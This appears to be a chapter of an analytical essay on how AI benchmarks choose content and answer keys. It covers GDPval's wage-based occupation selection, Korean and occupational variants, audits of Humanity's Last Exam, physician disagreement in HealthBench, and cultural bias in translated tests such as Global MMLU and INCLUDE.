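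The tilt also affects what people mean by reasoning. According to Baack and colleagues, the MMLU-Pro paper describes subjects like mathematics and physics as "reasoning-focused" and subjects like history and law as "knowledge-heavy". But lawyers also reason when they apply old cases to new facts. A benchmark that adds "reasoning" questions under this definition will tend to add calculation.

Outside this group, mathematics is even more prominent. Baack and colleagues list ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as tests of mathematics, although one of the ten is GPQA-Diamond, which has no mathematics category in their own breakdown. In 2025, developers highlighted AIME 2025 more often than any other benchmark, in 46.8% of announcements. Its questions are very hard, but they come from an American competition for high school students, who are not generally considered experts.

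### How GDPval chose its occupations

Occupations such as financial manager have no syllabus, so tests of professional work need a different way to choose their content. OpenAI used American economic statistics for this purpose in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024. To qualify, an occupation had to be "predominantly digital", meaning that at least 60% of its tasks were digital. GPT-4o labeled each task as digital or not, using task lists from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. Tasks that O\*NET rates as relevant, important and frequent counted for more. The selection rule was to take the five qualifying occupations with the largest total wages in each sector, which would give 45 occupations rather than 44. The 44 include lawyers,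 software developers, nurse practitioners and real estate agents, and together they earn about $3 trillion a year.

Patwardhan and colleagues call these the "highest-earning" occupations, meaning those with the highest total wages (the number of workers multiplied by their average pay), not the highest average pay. An occupation with 100,000 people on $50,000 each ($5 billion in total) would rank above one with 10,000 people on $200,000 each ($2 billion). The rule therefore favours work that American employers buy in large quantities and that people do mostly at a computer, regardless of how difficult it is or how long it takes to learn.

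OpenAI recruited experts only after that. Candidates needed at least four years in the occupation, and those recruited averaged 14. They also needed a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Most of the former employers on the published list are American, including Goldman Sachs and the US Air Force, and a few are British, such as BBC News. These criteria select people who did well inside organizations, often large ones, so a solicitor who has run a one-person practice for 30 years might struggle to show a promotion.

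Each expert turned a piece of real work into a task consisting of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional seven hours. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times. OpenAI chose the occupations based on wages but included 30 tasks for each, whatever the occupation's size, for a total of 1,320. It released 220 of these, five for each occupation.

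Other experts from the same occupation graded work on the 220 released tasks by comparing the model's version with the human expert's, without labels showing which was which. Some of the work still contained clues to its source. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, for example, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right verdict and graders judged independently, that rate would mean each grader was right about 82% of the time.

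Of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Because ties count in the model's favour, parity lies somewhere above 50%. For example, two equally good professionals who tied a tenth of the time would each win or tie 55% of comparisons. The result is well over a year old, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

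The human standard has changed too, because many professionals now work with AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) tested GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the 220 public tasks and compared its output with the work of experts who had no AI help and, separately, of experts who did. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones, and the assisted experts took about 23% less time than the unassisted ones. A language model judged these comparisons, and it agreed with human experts in 23 of the 32 cases that the researchers checked. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but matching experts is clearly harder when they can use AI.

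### A Korean version

South Korea has its own version of the test, Ko-GDPval. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 170 tasks in Korean, covering 58 occupations across 11 industries. The occupations include lawyers, accountants, infection-control specialists and underwriters of large construction projects. The instructions and grading rubrics use the statutes, formulas and procedures that apply in each field in Korea. In one task, a compliance officer at a financial firm must screen transactions against four money-laundering rules, then report the results in a document for the regulator and a matching spreadsheet. In another, a law firm checks its own advertising and must cite the statute and article behind every judgement.

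Upstage built Ko-GDPval and also makes Solar Open 2, one of the models that the benchmark ranks. The company reports results for three models on both Ko-GDPval and GDPval-AA, a variant of OpenAI's benchmark. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, which compare models with each other, so its scores don't show how any model would do against a professional.

| Model | GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | Ko-GDPval |
|---|---|---|
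| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1187 | 85.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1145 | 81.0 |
| Solar Open 2 | 1128 | 86.8 |

Solar Open 2 ranks last of the three models on the mostly American tasks but first on the Korean ones, while the other two keep their order. The gaps are small, however. On the mostly American tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash leads Solar Open 2 by 59 Elo points, which means it would win about 58% of comparisons between them. On the Korean tasks, Solar Open 2 leads by 1.8 points, over only 170 tasks.

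The reversal has several possible explanations. Solar Open 2 may have more knowledge of Korean law and office practice, which would be a real advantage for a Korean customer. Upstage credits its Korean training data and the office-work scenarios it built for training. A company that designs both the training scenarios and the test may also unintentionally teach its model what the test rewards. The scoring method may matter too, since Ko-GDPval grades work against rubrics while GDPval-AA compares pairs of answers. An independent Korean group could separate these explanations by writing new tasks and testing the same models on them.

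Upstage's Ko-GDPval comparison doesn't show how the strongest American models would do in a Korean office, because the only American models it includes are Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both small and fast, which scored 68.3 and 59.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model more than six times the size of Upstage's Solar Open 2, scored highest at 86.9, a tenth of a point ahead of Solar Open 2. That result suggests Upstage did not write a test that only its own model could win.

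### Same occupation, different verdict

Two tests of the same occupation can conflict even when both are American. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) built the *ORQA* benchmark from documents that govern people's work, such as safety rules, licensing standards and professional guidelines. For each occupation, they listed trusted websites and had a language model extract short passages and turn them into questions with six possible answers. Automated checks then removed weak questions, including any that three smaller models could all answer. The final benchmark has 480 questions on 116 occupations and, unlike GDPval, includes manual jobs such as sheet metal work.

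Nine occupations appear in both GDPval and ORQA. For these, Krishnan and colleagues grouped models' success rates against professionals on GDPval into three bands and compared them with average accuracy on ORQA.

| Occupation | GDPval success rate | ORQA accuracy | ORQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisors | 50% or more | 64.2% | 8 |
| Lawyers | 50% or more | 42.2% | 6 |
| Real estate sales agents | 50% or more | 32.6% | 3 |
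| Industrial engineers | 25–49% | 94.1% | 3 |
| Mechanical engineers | 25–49% | 67.5% | 8 |
| Software developers | 25–49% | 65.9% | 3 |
| Financial managers | 25–49% | 57.0% | 3 |
| Real estate brokers | 25–49% | 28.4% | 9 |
| Nurse practitioners | Under 25% | 82.8% | 4 |

Krishnan and colleagues see "directional agreement" here, but ORQA accuracy appears to rise as the GDPval band falls. It averages about 46% for the three occupations in GDPval's top band, 63% for the five in the middle and 83% for the one at the bottom. With three to nine questions per occupation, this pattern could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the two benchmarks are opposed, but it doesn't support the idea that they agree either.

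The results for lawyers may reflect a difference in tasks. GDPval has lawyers produce and judge long documents, while ORQA requires a model to pick out the specific provision that a source contains. A model could plausibly write a persuasive memo but be unable to recall the exact rule, and both skills matter in a law office. The results are reversed for nurse practitioners. Models did well on questions from public health agencies and state boards, but on GDPval they rarely matched nurse practitioners' work.

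The two benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the five models tested on both (1 would mean identical order). Weighting ORQA's occupations by their total wages raised the top score from 62.4% to 66.8% but didn't change the top three models or their order. A company choosing between models could probably use either benchmark, but it would get different answers from them about whether a model can do a lawyer's job.

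ORQA also shows how local occupational knowledge can be. One question for veterinarians is about the maximum concentration of an anaesthetic gas in the air, according to the US workplace safety agency. The answer is 2 parts per million over an hour, but vets in other countries have different regulators. A question for flight attendants is about boarding pay at GoJet, an American regional airline, when passengers leave a delayed plane and board again. The answer is in the airline's union agreement. An experienced flight attendant at another airline would have no particular reason to know it, so a wrong answer isn't much evidence that a model falls short of professional knowledge. Most workers can also look things up, and models with web search did far better overall. The leading ones reached 78% to 80% on the multiple-choice questions.

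A model's score can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the occupation tested. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests models on 70 requests about spreadsheets and data files, in fields such as construction, insurance and healthcare. The researchers work at Surge AI, which supplies human-made data to AI developers. Professionals wrote each request, based on work in which AI models had failed them. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion in its rubric, about 11 on average. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of attempts. The median for the 20 model configurations was 19.3%.

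These numbers measure something different from GDPval's, which are much higher. If a model met each of 11 criteria 92% of the time, independently, it would meet all 11, and so pass, on about 40% of tasks. Whether it is too harsh to fail a model for missing one criterion depends on the job. In one task, a model had to list the tenancies whose rent might soon change, and it left out three. A property manager who relied on that list could miss a deadline, however good the rest of it was. Selecting tasks that models had already failed also made low scores more likely, as it did for *Humanity's Last Exam*. And a pass rate against a rubric includes no comparison with a person, so it doesn't show how often a busy colleague would have found all the tenancies.

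*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) applies two scoring rules to the same answers. On 22 questions about marketing and sales, three leading models averaged 80.1% under standard scoring but only 31.8% under a "Complete Answer" rule, which appears to give credit only when nothing is missing. Claude Fable 5, released during the research, scored 85.2% and 40.9%. Developers and critics could therefore support opposite claims about the models' professional competence with accurate figures from the same test.

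### The case for an American sample

OpenAI can reasonably defend GDPval's American focus, because every benchmark has to start somewhere and the United States has a large economy with unusually detailed statistics about what people do at work. Patwardhan and colleagues state the American basis in their abstract and publish the rule that selected the occupations, which gives critics something definite to dispute. They also call the benchmark a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work and acknowledge that it leaves out manual work, communication between people, proprietary software and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* has no comparable rule for its subjects, whose shares depended largely on what contributors submitted and what passed screening by models and reviewers.

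Some of the work is probably similar in other countries. A mechanical engineer's drawing or a sales forecast in a spreadsheet may look much the same in Toronto as in Texas. It seems reasonable to treat GDPval as evidence about such work outside the United States until someone shows otherwise, but to be more careful with tax, law, property and nursing, where local rules affect what workers produce.

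The defence is weaker when people make the claim without naming the country. GDPval's title refers to "real-world economically valuable tasks", but which tasks are valuable depends on the economy. Farming falls below the 5% threshold in the United States. In a country where farming produces a fifth of national output, the same rule would include the sector, but the requirement for digital work would exclude most of the people in it. Using the same method in a largely agricultural economy would therefore miss much of the expertise there.

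Other countries with similar statistics can easily repeat the selection, but grading takes much more work. For each model, OpenAI collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, and the average comparison took more than an hour. Grading one model therefore took about 2,000 hours of professional time, or roughly a year of full-time work, not including the time to write the tasks. This workload may help explain why Upstage graded its Korean tasks with rubrics instead of asking Korean professionals to compare each model's work with a colleague's.

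## What happens when experts disagree about the right answer

Most answer keys begin as one person's opinion. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the contributor's answer became the key after a brief review. To score a model, the organizers had another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compare its responses with the key. According to the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), this grader allows for differences of format, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. But a model whose answer differs in substance gets no credit, even if a second expert would have given that answer, and the score does not show the disagreement.

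### Four reasons to reject a key

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a correction of the exam by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a physics question whose author confused three different energies and got a negative value for a quantity that has to be positive.

Other answer keys depend on how one reads the question. In one question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, the keyed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, objected that people have made only five atoms of it and that theory predicts it would be a solid. The answer depends on whether "noble gas" means any element in that column of the periodic table or only one that is actually a gas.

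Experts may also disagree because the science is unsettled. According to another answer key, adult snakeflies feed on nectar. FutureHouse found reports of related insects feeding on nectar, but no good source for snakeflies. More fieldwork might settle the question in a way that a vote among entomologists wouldn't.

Finally, two experts can both be right by the standards of their own training. A question in *Humanity's Last Exam* concerned speculative decoding, a method in which one language model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. If the same model does both jobs, what proportion of the draft should it accept? The contributor answered slightly less than 1, because graphics chips perform the two calculations in different ways and introduce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to exactly 1, which follows from the formula:

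acceptance rate = min(1, target probability / draft probability) = 1

They classify the original answer as an error. That is probably right for a question about the algorithm, but an engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware might disagree. Doctors from two countries can disagree in a similar way when each follows their own country's guideline.

The right remedy depends on why the experts disagree. A wrong answer key needs correcting and an ambiguous question needs rewriting, while an unsettled question probably doesn't belong in the test. Where schools of thought differ, the key should accept both answers or specify whose practice it follows. An audit that only counts dissenting experts doesn't show which remedy a question needs.

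### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse used human experts and its own AI tools to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. The Decoder reported the finding in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that AI models would get wrong. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong answer key appears to fail it. If 5% of the 70,000 logged attempts had wrong keys and all of those got past the models, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers, or 27%. The filter, which was meant to find hard questions, would have made errors about five times as common, and reviewers would have had a few minutes per question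 to find them.

The organizers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from the rule for counting a disagreement. The organizers did not count a question as disputed when only one expert disagreed with the answer. If they had, their figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's.

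The number of objections required to count an answer as disputed can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose three reviewers check each question, and 15% of the reference answers are wrong. Each reviewer spots a wrong answer 80% of the time and mistakenly objects to a correct one 5% of the time. If one objection is enough, the audit reports 27% of the answers as disputed. If two are required, it reports 14%. The stricter rule gets closer to the true 15% here, but only because the lone dissenters are mostly mistaken. If they were often the only reviewers who knew the topic, the 27% would deserve more attention.

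The two audits also used different standards of evidence. FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published papers, while the organizers asked experts for their judgement, so the remaining four-point difference is unsurprising.

Phan and colleagues defend the 18% as normal for difficult expert tests and note that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. That seems fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the later *Nature* article, which still describes every question's solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

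### What has changed since

After releasing the exam, the organizers offered the public a bug bounty for reporting faults, and later announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks.

Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 public questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and solution, AI models made eight attempts at the question, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. These experts passed only 668 questions unchanged. Where a question seemed repairable, two separate teams of experts proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain "uncertain", some because the experts couldn't agree and others because nobody on the project knew enough to decide.

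Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers, since for some only the written solution needed work. The model scores give a better estimate of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points, from 14% to 52%, on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10 points on the whole text-only exam. If its accuracy on the unedited questions stayed the same, the edited ones make up about 26% of the text-only exam. Results for four other models imply almost the same share. This share isn't the answer key's error rate, because some edits only repaired formatting.

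Seven models scored about 8 to 12 points higher on the corrected exam. Part of the gain may be circular, since the experts could see AI models' answers when they decided which answer keys to change. An expert who is unsure of a key and sees several models agree on a different answer may well side with the models. Alibaba also makes some of the models it tested, although its Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals.

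The corrections were also uneven across subjects. Among the questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of mathematics answers and 38% of biology and medicine answers to be invalid. In engineering and the humanities, they labelled roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers uncertain. They limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought independent experts could reliably settle what was correct. Dropping the uncertain questions to get a cleaner test would therefore remove a disproportionate share of the humanities questions, which made up only 9% of the exam.

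### Where physicians disagree

For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians judged whether models' responses met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases of one response and one criterion each. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who did this at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases.

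Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the judgements into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others overall |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Responses meet some criteria more often than others |
| Case | 81.8% | Everything else, including the particular response |

Because responses vary in quality, the 82% in the table's last row includes variation between cases on which the physicians agreed, so it isn't the share of disagreement that the case explains. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies that disagreement within cases accounts for roughly three-fifths of all the variation. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method.

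Specialty explained very little of the disagreement. The disagreement rate was 20.8% for questions about family medicine, 24.1% for emergency medicine and 25.0% for ophthalmology, and no two specialties differed reliably after a correction for the number of comparisons. Physicians also disagreed about as often on cases within their own specialty as on other cases. But this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person usually graded.

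The analysis did not test for differences between countries. The 2.4% attributed to differences between physicians makes it unlikely that doctors in some countries are much stricter overall. But national differences in treatment wouldn't appear as overall strictness. A doctor in Brazil might object to one recommendation about dengue and accept everything else, and the analysis would attribute that objection to the case. The largest row of the table could therefore include a lot of national variation or almost none.

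Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians separately judged, as a group, whether the conversation left something uncertain in each of 8,526 cases. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the missing facts were obtainable or the wording was unclear, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Perhaps doctors who know that the evidence is unsettled can easily agree that a response should say so. Adding the missing details, possibly including the patient's country, would help, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

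### When the experts barely agree

Researchers who choose between proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, have much less to go on than doctors, who have guidelines and patient outcomes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) builds a benchmark from such choices to test whether AI models could take over some of this work.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers in the UK and US with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal in total. The team checked how often one researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other pair. Before the discussions, they matched 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

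Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, but only among preferences that researchers held with "strong" confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. Across all preferences, agreement after discussion was 49%. Talking to a partner therefore did not in itself bring researchers closer to the other pair, and most of the improvement came from excluding preferences held with less confidence.

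The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. The answer key for each pair is the preference of one confident researcher who scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agree with this key an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, at 60%, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The gap between the researchers and the best model is real, though with so few pairs each percentage is uncertain by about nine or ten points.

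Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| They had different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% |
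| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading and better writing might remove the first four causes of disagreement, which add up to 37%. Another 44% came from different expectations or priorities, as one would expect from competent people in a young field. The recruits came from two organizations, a fellowship programme and a research centre. A model that scored 77% would have learned to predict the preferences of people like them, and another group of safety researchers might well prefer different proposals.

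### The ceiling on a score

Disagreement among experts limits what a very high score can mean. An exam might have 100 questions, with sound official answers to 85 of them and official answers that many experts would reject for the other 15. A superb specialist who answers the 85 correctly and gives different but defensible answers to the other 15 would score 85%. A model that scores 93% must have matched the official answer on at least eight of the disputed questions. Its answers may reflect the same views as the question writers', the questions may have been in its training data, or it may have learned the writers' habits, but none of these would make it more expert than the specialist.

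Rankings near the top can also be wrong. Suppose model A answers 81 of the sound questions correctly and never matches the answer key on the disputed questions, while model B answers 77 sound questions correctly and matches the key on six disputed ones. B ranks higher, 83 to 81, even though A did better on the sound questions.

If the organizers' overall estimate of 15.4% disagreement is right, the ceiling for *Humanity's Last Exam* as published is around 85%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4%, which leaves room to improve by about 23 points rather than the 39 points between its score and 100%. The ceiling is approximate because some of the dissenting experts will have been wrong.

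For *TASTE*, the ceiling depends on why the researchers disagreed. If one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time, by the same reasoning as for GDPval's graders. A perfect judge would then score about 87%. But if they disagree because they have different priorities, there is no perfect judge, and a higher score only means a closer match to the people who supplied the answer key.

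Benchmark developers can raise the ceiling on scores by having more experts answer the questions before release. GPQA had two other experts attempt each question. They gave the question writer's answer 65% of the time, and acknowledged their own mistake in about a quarter of the other cases. The GPQA-Diamond subset contains only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. This filter should remove most questions with wrong answer keys, but it would also remove a good question on which two schools of thought give different answers.

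### How a majority vote can erase a minority tradition

Another common remedy is to let several experts vote on the answer key. Suppose the voters are picked at random from a pool in which 80% of the experts trained in countries where drug A is the standard first treatment for some condition, and 20% in countries where drug B is. Both drugs are reasonable choices.

| Number of experts voting | Chance that the key is drug B |
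|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 9 | 2% |

The table would be the same if drug B were simply a mistake that a fifth of experts make, and it would then be a strong argument for larger panels. Voting doesn't separate common errors from minority traditions, so a panel that removes more of the errors also removes more of the traditions. With nine voters on each question, a model that follows drug B's guideline would fail nearly every such question. A hospital in a country that uses that guideline would see a low score for the model that suits it best.

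Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping all the experts' answers, so that readers can tell a mistake from agreement with a minority of physicians. That would need more graders than HealthBench used. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of its cases, so nearly every disagreement is a tie. No physician judged the same case twice, which would help to separate slips from settled opinions. Slips may be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Larger panels would be most useful if developers also recorded where each expert trained, since a 7–2 split means something different when the two dissenters trained in the same country.

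### How much is settled

Benchmark authors can fairly reply that most of their questions are not controversial. Chemists use the same periodic table, and mathematicians accept the same proofs. Even in *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose questions are deliberately obscure, the auditors accepted about 85% of the answers. Physicians agreed on more than three-quarters of HealthBench cases. Errors also tend to affect rival models in similar ways. The corrections by Zhai and colleagues did not change the order of the seven models, except to separate two that had tied. A few disputed answers make little difference to someone who wants to know which model is better at chemistry, or whether a score has risen from 20% to 50%.

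This reply is strong for mathematics and most of the natural sciences. It is weaker for professional practice, because agreement is reassuring only if the people who agree could have been expected to differ. One question in *Humanity's Last Exam* asked how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine stays usable once opened in a sterile environment. The contributor answered one hour, citing the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets American standards for medicines, although the question didn't mention the United States. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the same document and concluded that the user must give the medicine immediately.

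## Translated and locally written tests

To test a model in another language, a developer can machine-translate an existing test, pay speakers of the language to check the translation, or ask local experts to write new questions. If a developer translated the question about the ampoule into Korean, its answer key would still follow the American pharmacopeia, so a pharmacist in Seoul who followed different rules could lose the point.

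### What each method keeps and loses

| Method | What stays the same across languages | What is lost or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Questions, answers and mix of subjects | Accurate wording, local content |
| Translation checked by speakers | Questions, answers and mix of subjects | Local content |
| New questions by local experts | At most the format and list of subjects | Direct comparison between languages |

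Machine translation is cheap, and it makes results easy to compare across languages because the questions are the same in each. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) used mathematics problems that GPT-4o had translated into ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked each translation against the English for meaning, mathematical consistency, solvability and fluency. The paper describes this check as a screen for obvious errors. It is probably adequate for an equation but riskier for a legal term with no exact equivalent, since both models might make the same mistake about its meaning.

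Human checkers can catch translation mistakes, so a wrong answer is more likely to be the model's error. But they normally leave the content unchanged, so a well-translated question about American accounting rules still tests knowledge of those rules.

When local experts write a test, they can ask about the rules, institutions and vocabulary that people around them use, but the scores are less comparable across languages. If a model scores 80% on a Spanish test and 75% on a separate Telugu one, its Telugu may be weaker or the Telugu questions may be harder.

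### Which MMLU questions depend on culture

The most detailed study of a translated test is *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), which examines MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark of 57 subjects compiled from English sources. For the study, 200 professional and volunteer annotators read 2,850 of the questions in English, 50 drawn at random from each subject. They marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region or an English dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and a label counted if at least half of them applied it. *Global MMLU* classes questions with any of the three labels as "culturally sensitive" and the rest as "culturally agnostic".

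By this rule, 792 questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive. The paper's introduction slightly overstates the result by describing the 28% as questions that need knowledge of Western cultures. Among questions with a single culture label, 86.5% were Western. Among those with a single region label, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Applied to the 28%, these proportions suggest that about 24% of the sample required Western knowledge. The United States accounted for 73.9% of the Western-culture questions that annotators could tie to one country, and the United Kingdom for 8%.

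Annotators marked 68% of humanities questions as culturally sensitive, compared with 35% in the social sciences, 5% in medicine and 2% in STEM. They marked every question in a subject called Moral Scenarios as culturally sensitive, because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

Annotators found no culturally sensitive questions in Clinical Knowledge, but their labels covered only customs, places and dialects. No label covered answers that would change under another country's treatment guidelines. Doctors in Jakarta and Chicago could therefore give different answers to a question labeled "culturally agnostic", and the 28% may undercount the questions whose answers vary by country.

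### How far the rankings moved

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, then separately on the culturally agnostic and culturally sensitive questions. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic questions, by 3.7 places in total, and 5.7 changed rank on the sensitive questions, by 7.3 places in total. Most of these models moved only one place. Rankings in Chinese and Hindi changed the most with the choice of subset.

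Singh and colleagues conclude that culturally sensitive questions make rankings more volatile, but some of this is arithmetic. A model's overall score weights each subset by its size:

overall = 0.28 × sensitive + 0.72 × agnostic

If a model scores 70% on the sensitive questions and 60% on the agnostic ones, its overall score is about 63%, which is 7 points from its sensitive score and 3 from its agnostic score. Because the sensitive subset is smaller, a model's score on it is always about 2.6 times as far from the overall score as its agnostic score is. Rankings based on the sensitive subset would therefore tend to move more even if the labels had nothing to do with culture.

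The subsets also differ in subject. Humanities and social science make up 82% of the sensitive questions but 29% of the agnostic ones, while STEM makes up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the agnostic ones. A model that is relatively weak at mathematics would therefore rise in the rankings on the sensitive questions without knowing any more about American history. The models that tended to rise were from the Aya Expanse and Command R families, developed by Cohere. Cohere also employed several of the researchers, though annotators' votes determined the labels, not the models' results.

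Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. On the full sample, models did better on the culturally sensitive questions, which Singh and colleagues attribute to those questions coming from easier subjects. They also built a smaller version with 200 culturally sensitive and 200 culturally agnostic questions per language, all translated or edited by people. On that version, models did worse on the sensitive questions, and their scores varied more between languages. This is better evidence of a cultural effect than the changes in rank. The recommendation to publish a separate score for each subset doesn't depend on the rankings.

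### What human checking changed

Global MMLU used Google Translate to translate all of MMLU, about 14,000 questions, into 41 languages. Professionals then reviewed questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and volunteers reviewed questions in 11 other languages. For ten more, Global MMLU used human translations that OpenAI had already published. The remaining 16 languages have only the machine translation.

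The professionals edited 38.5% of the questions, but some of those edits only improved the style. Volunteers edited an average of 362 questions per language. A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to be in the volunteer group, so most of a "community translated" test could still be machine-translated.

The effect of checking translations varied by language. Models generally did better on the human translations in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translations in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text, so the machine translations resembled their training data more closely. If so, machine-translated tests, the cheapest kind, can overstate a model's ability in the languages where developers are least likely to have a colleague who would notice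 the problem.

### Mathematics in Spanish

A low score on a translated law exam could reflect poor language skills or ignorance of the law. Mathematics helps separate the two, because its answers don't vary by country. *AI4Math* consists of 105 university-level problems that Latin American students wrote in Spanish. The test therefore has local authors and natural Spanish but almost no local content.

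*AI4Math* (Peñaloza Perez, 2025) reports results for six models on the same problems in Spanish and English. Only GPT-4o showed a significant difference, and it did better in Spanish. The students had tried problems on GPT-4o while writing them, which makes its result the hardest to interpret.

These models, then, seem to have lost little accuracy by reading and reasoning in Spanish. If one of them did badly on Mexican tax law, it would more likely be because it didn't know the law than because its Spanish was poor. But the test is too small to rule out modest differences. For example, if switching language changed the outcome on 15% of the problems, the margin of error on the gap between the two scores would be about seven points. The result also doesn't carry over to Yoruba, because Spanish is among the best-represented languages on the internet.

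### Regional exams

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collected academic and professional exams in 44 languages from the places where people speak them, instead of translating MMLU. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 91 languages and 86 countries, with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions. Native speakers checked the questions, which were extracted from sources such as school exams, professional licensing exams and driving tests.

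The new version sorts questions by how their answers relate to a place. Some questions, such as physics problems, have the same answer everywhere. Others, such as those about speed limits or prescription rules, have answers that vary by country. A third group concerns fixed facts about one region, which may be widely documented, like a major historical event, or found mainly in local sources, like the name of a traditional instrument.

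Romanou and colleagues also translated every question into English with GPT-5.5. The table gives average accuracy across the original languages, with accuracy in English in brackets.

| Type of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | 81.1% (75.5%) | 78.7% (76.0%) | 77.0% (76.0%) |
| Answer depends on the country | 77.7% (69.7%) | 76.2% (71.6%) | 75.9% (67.7%) |
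| Widely documented regional fact | 86.4% (81.7%) | 86.1% (82.5%) | 83.3% (82.2%) |
| Fact found mainly in local sources | 75.2% (63.3%) | 72.5% (63.4%) | 67.0% (60.8%) |
| All questions | 79.7% (71.2%) | 77.5% (71.3%) | 74.5% (70.2%) |

All three models do best on famous facts about a region and worst on facts that mostly local people write about. The gap is 11 to 16 points in the original language. A model could therefore do well or badly on a test of whether it "knows about Ghana", depending on which kind of fact the test writers chose.

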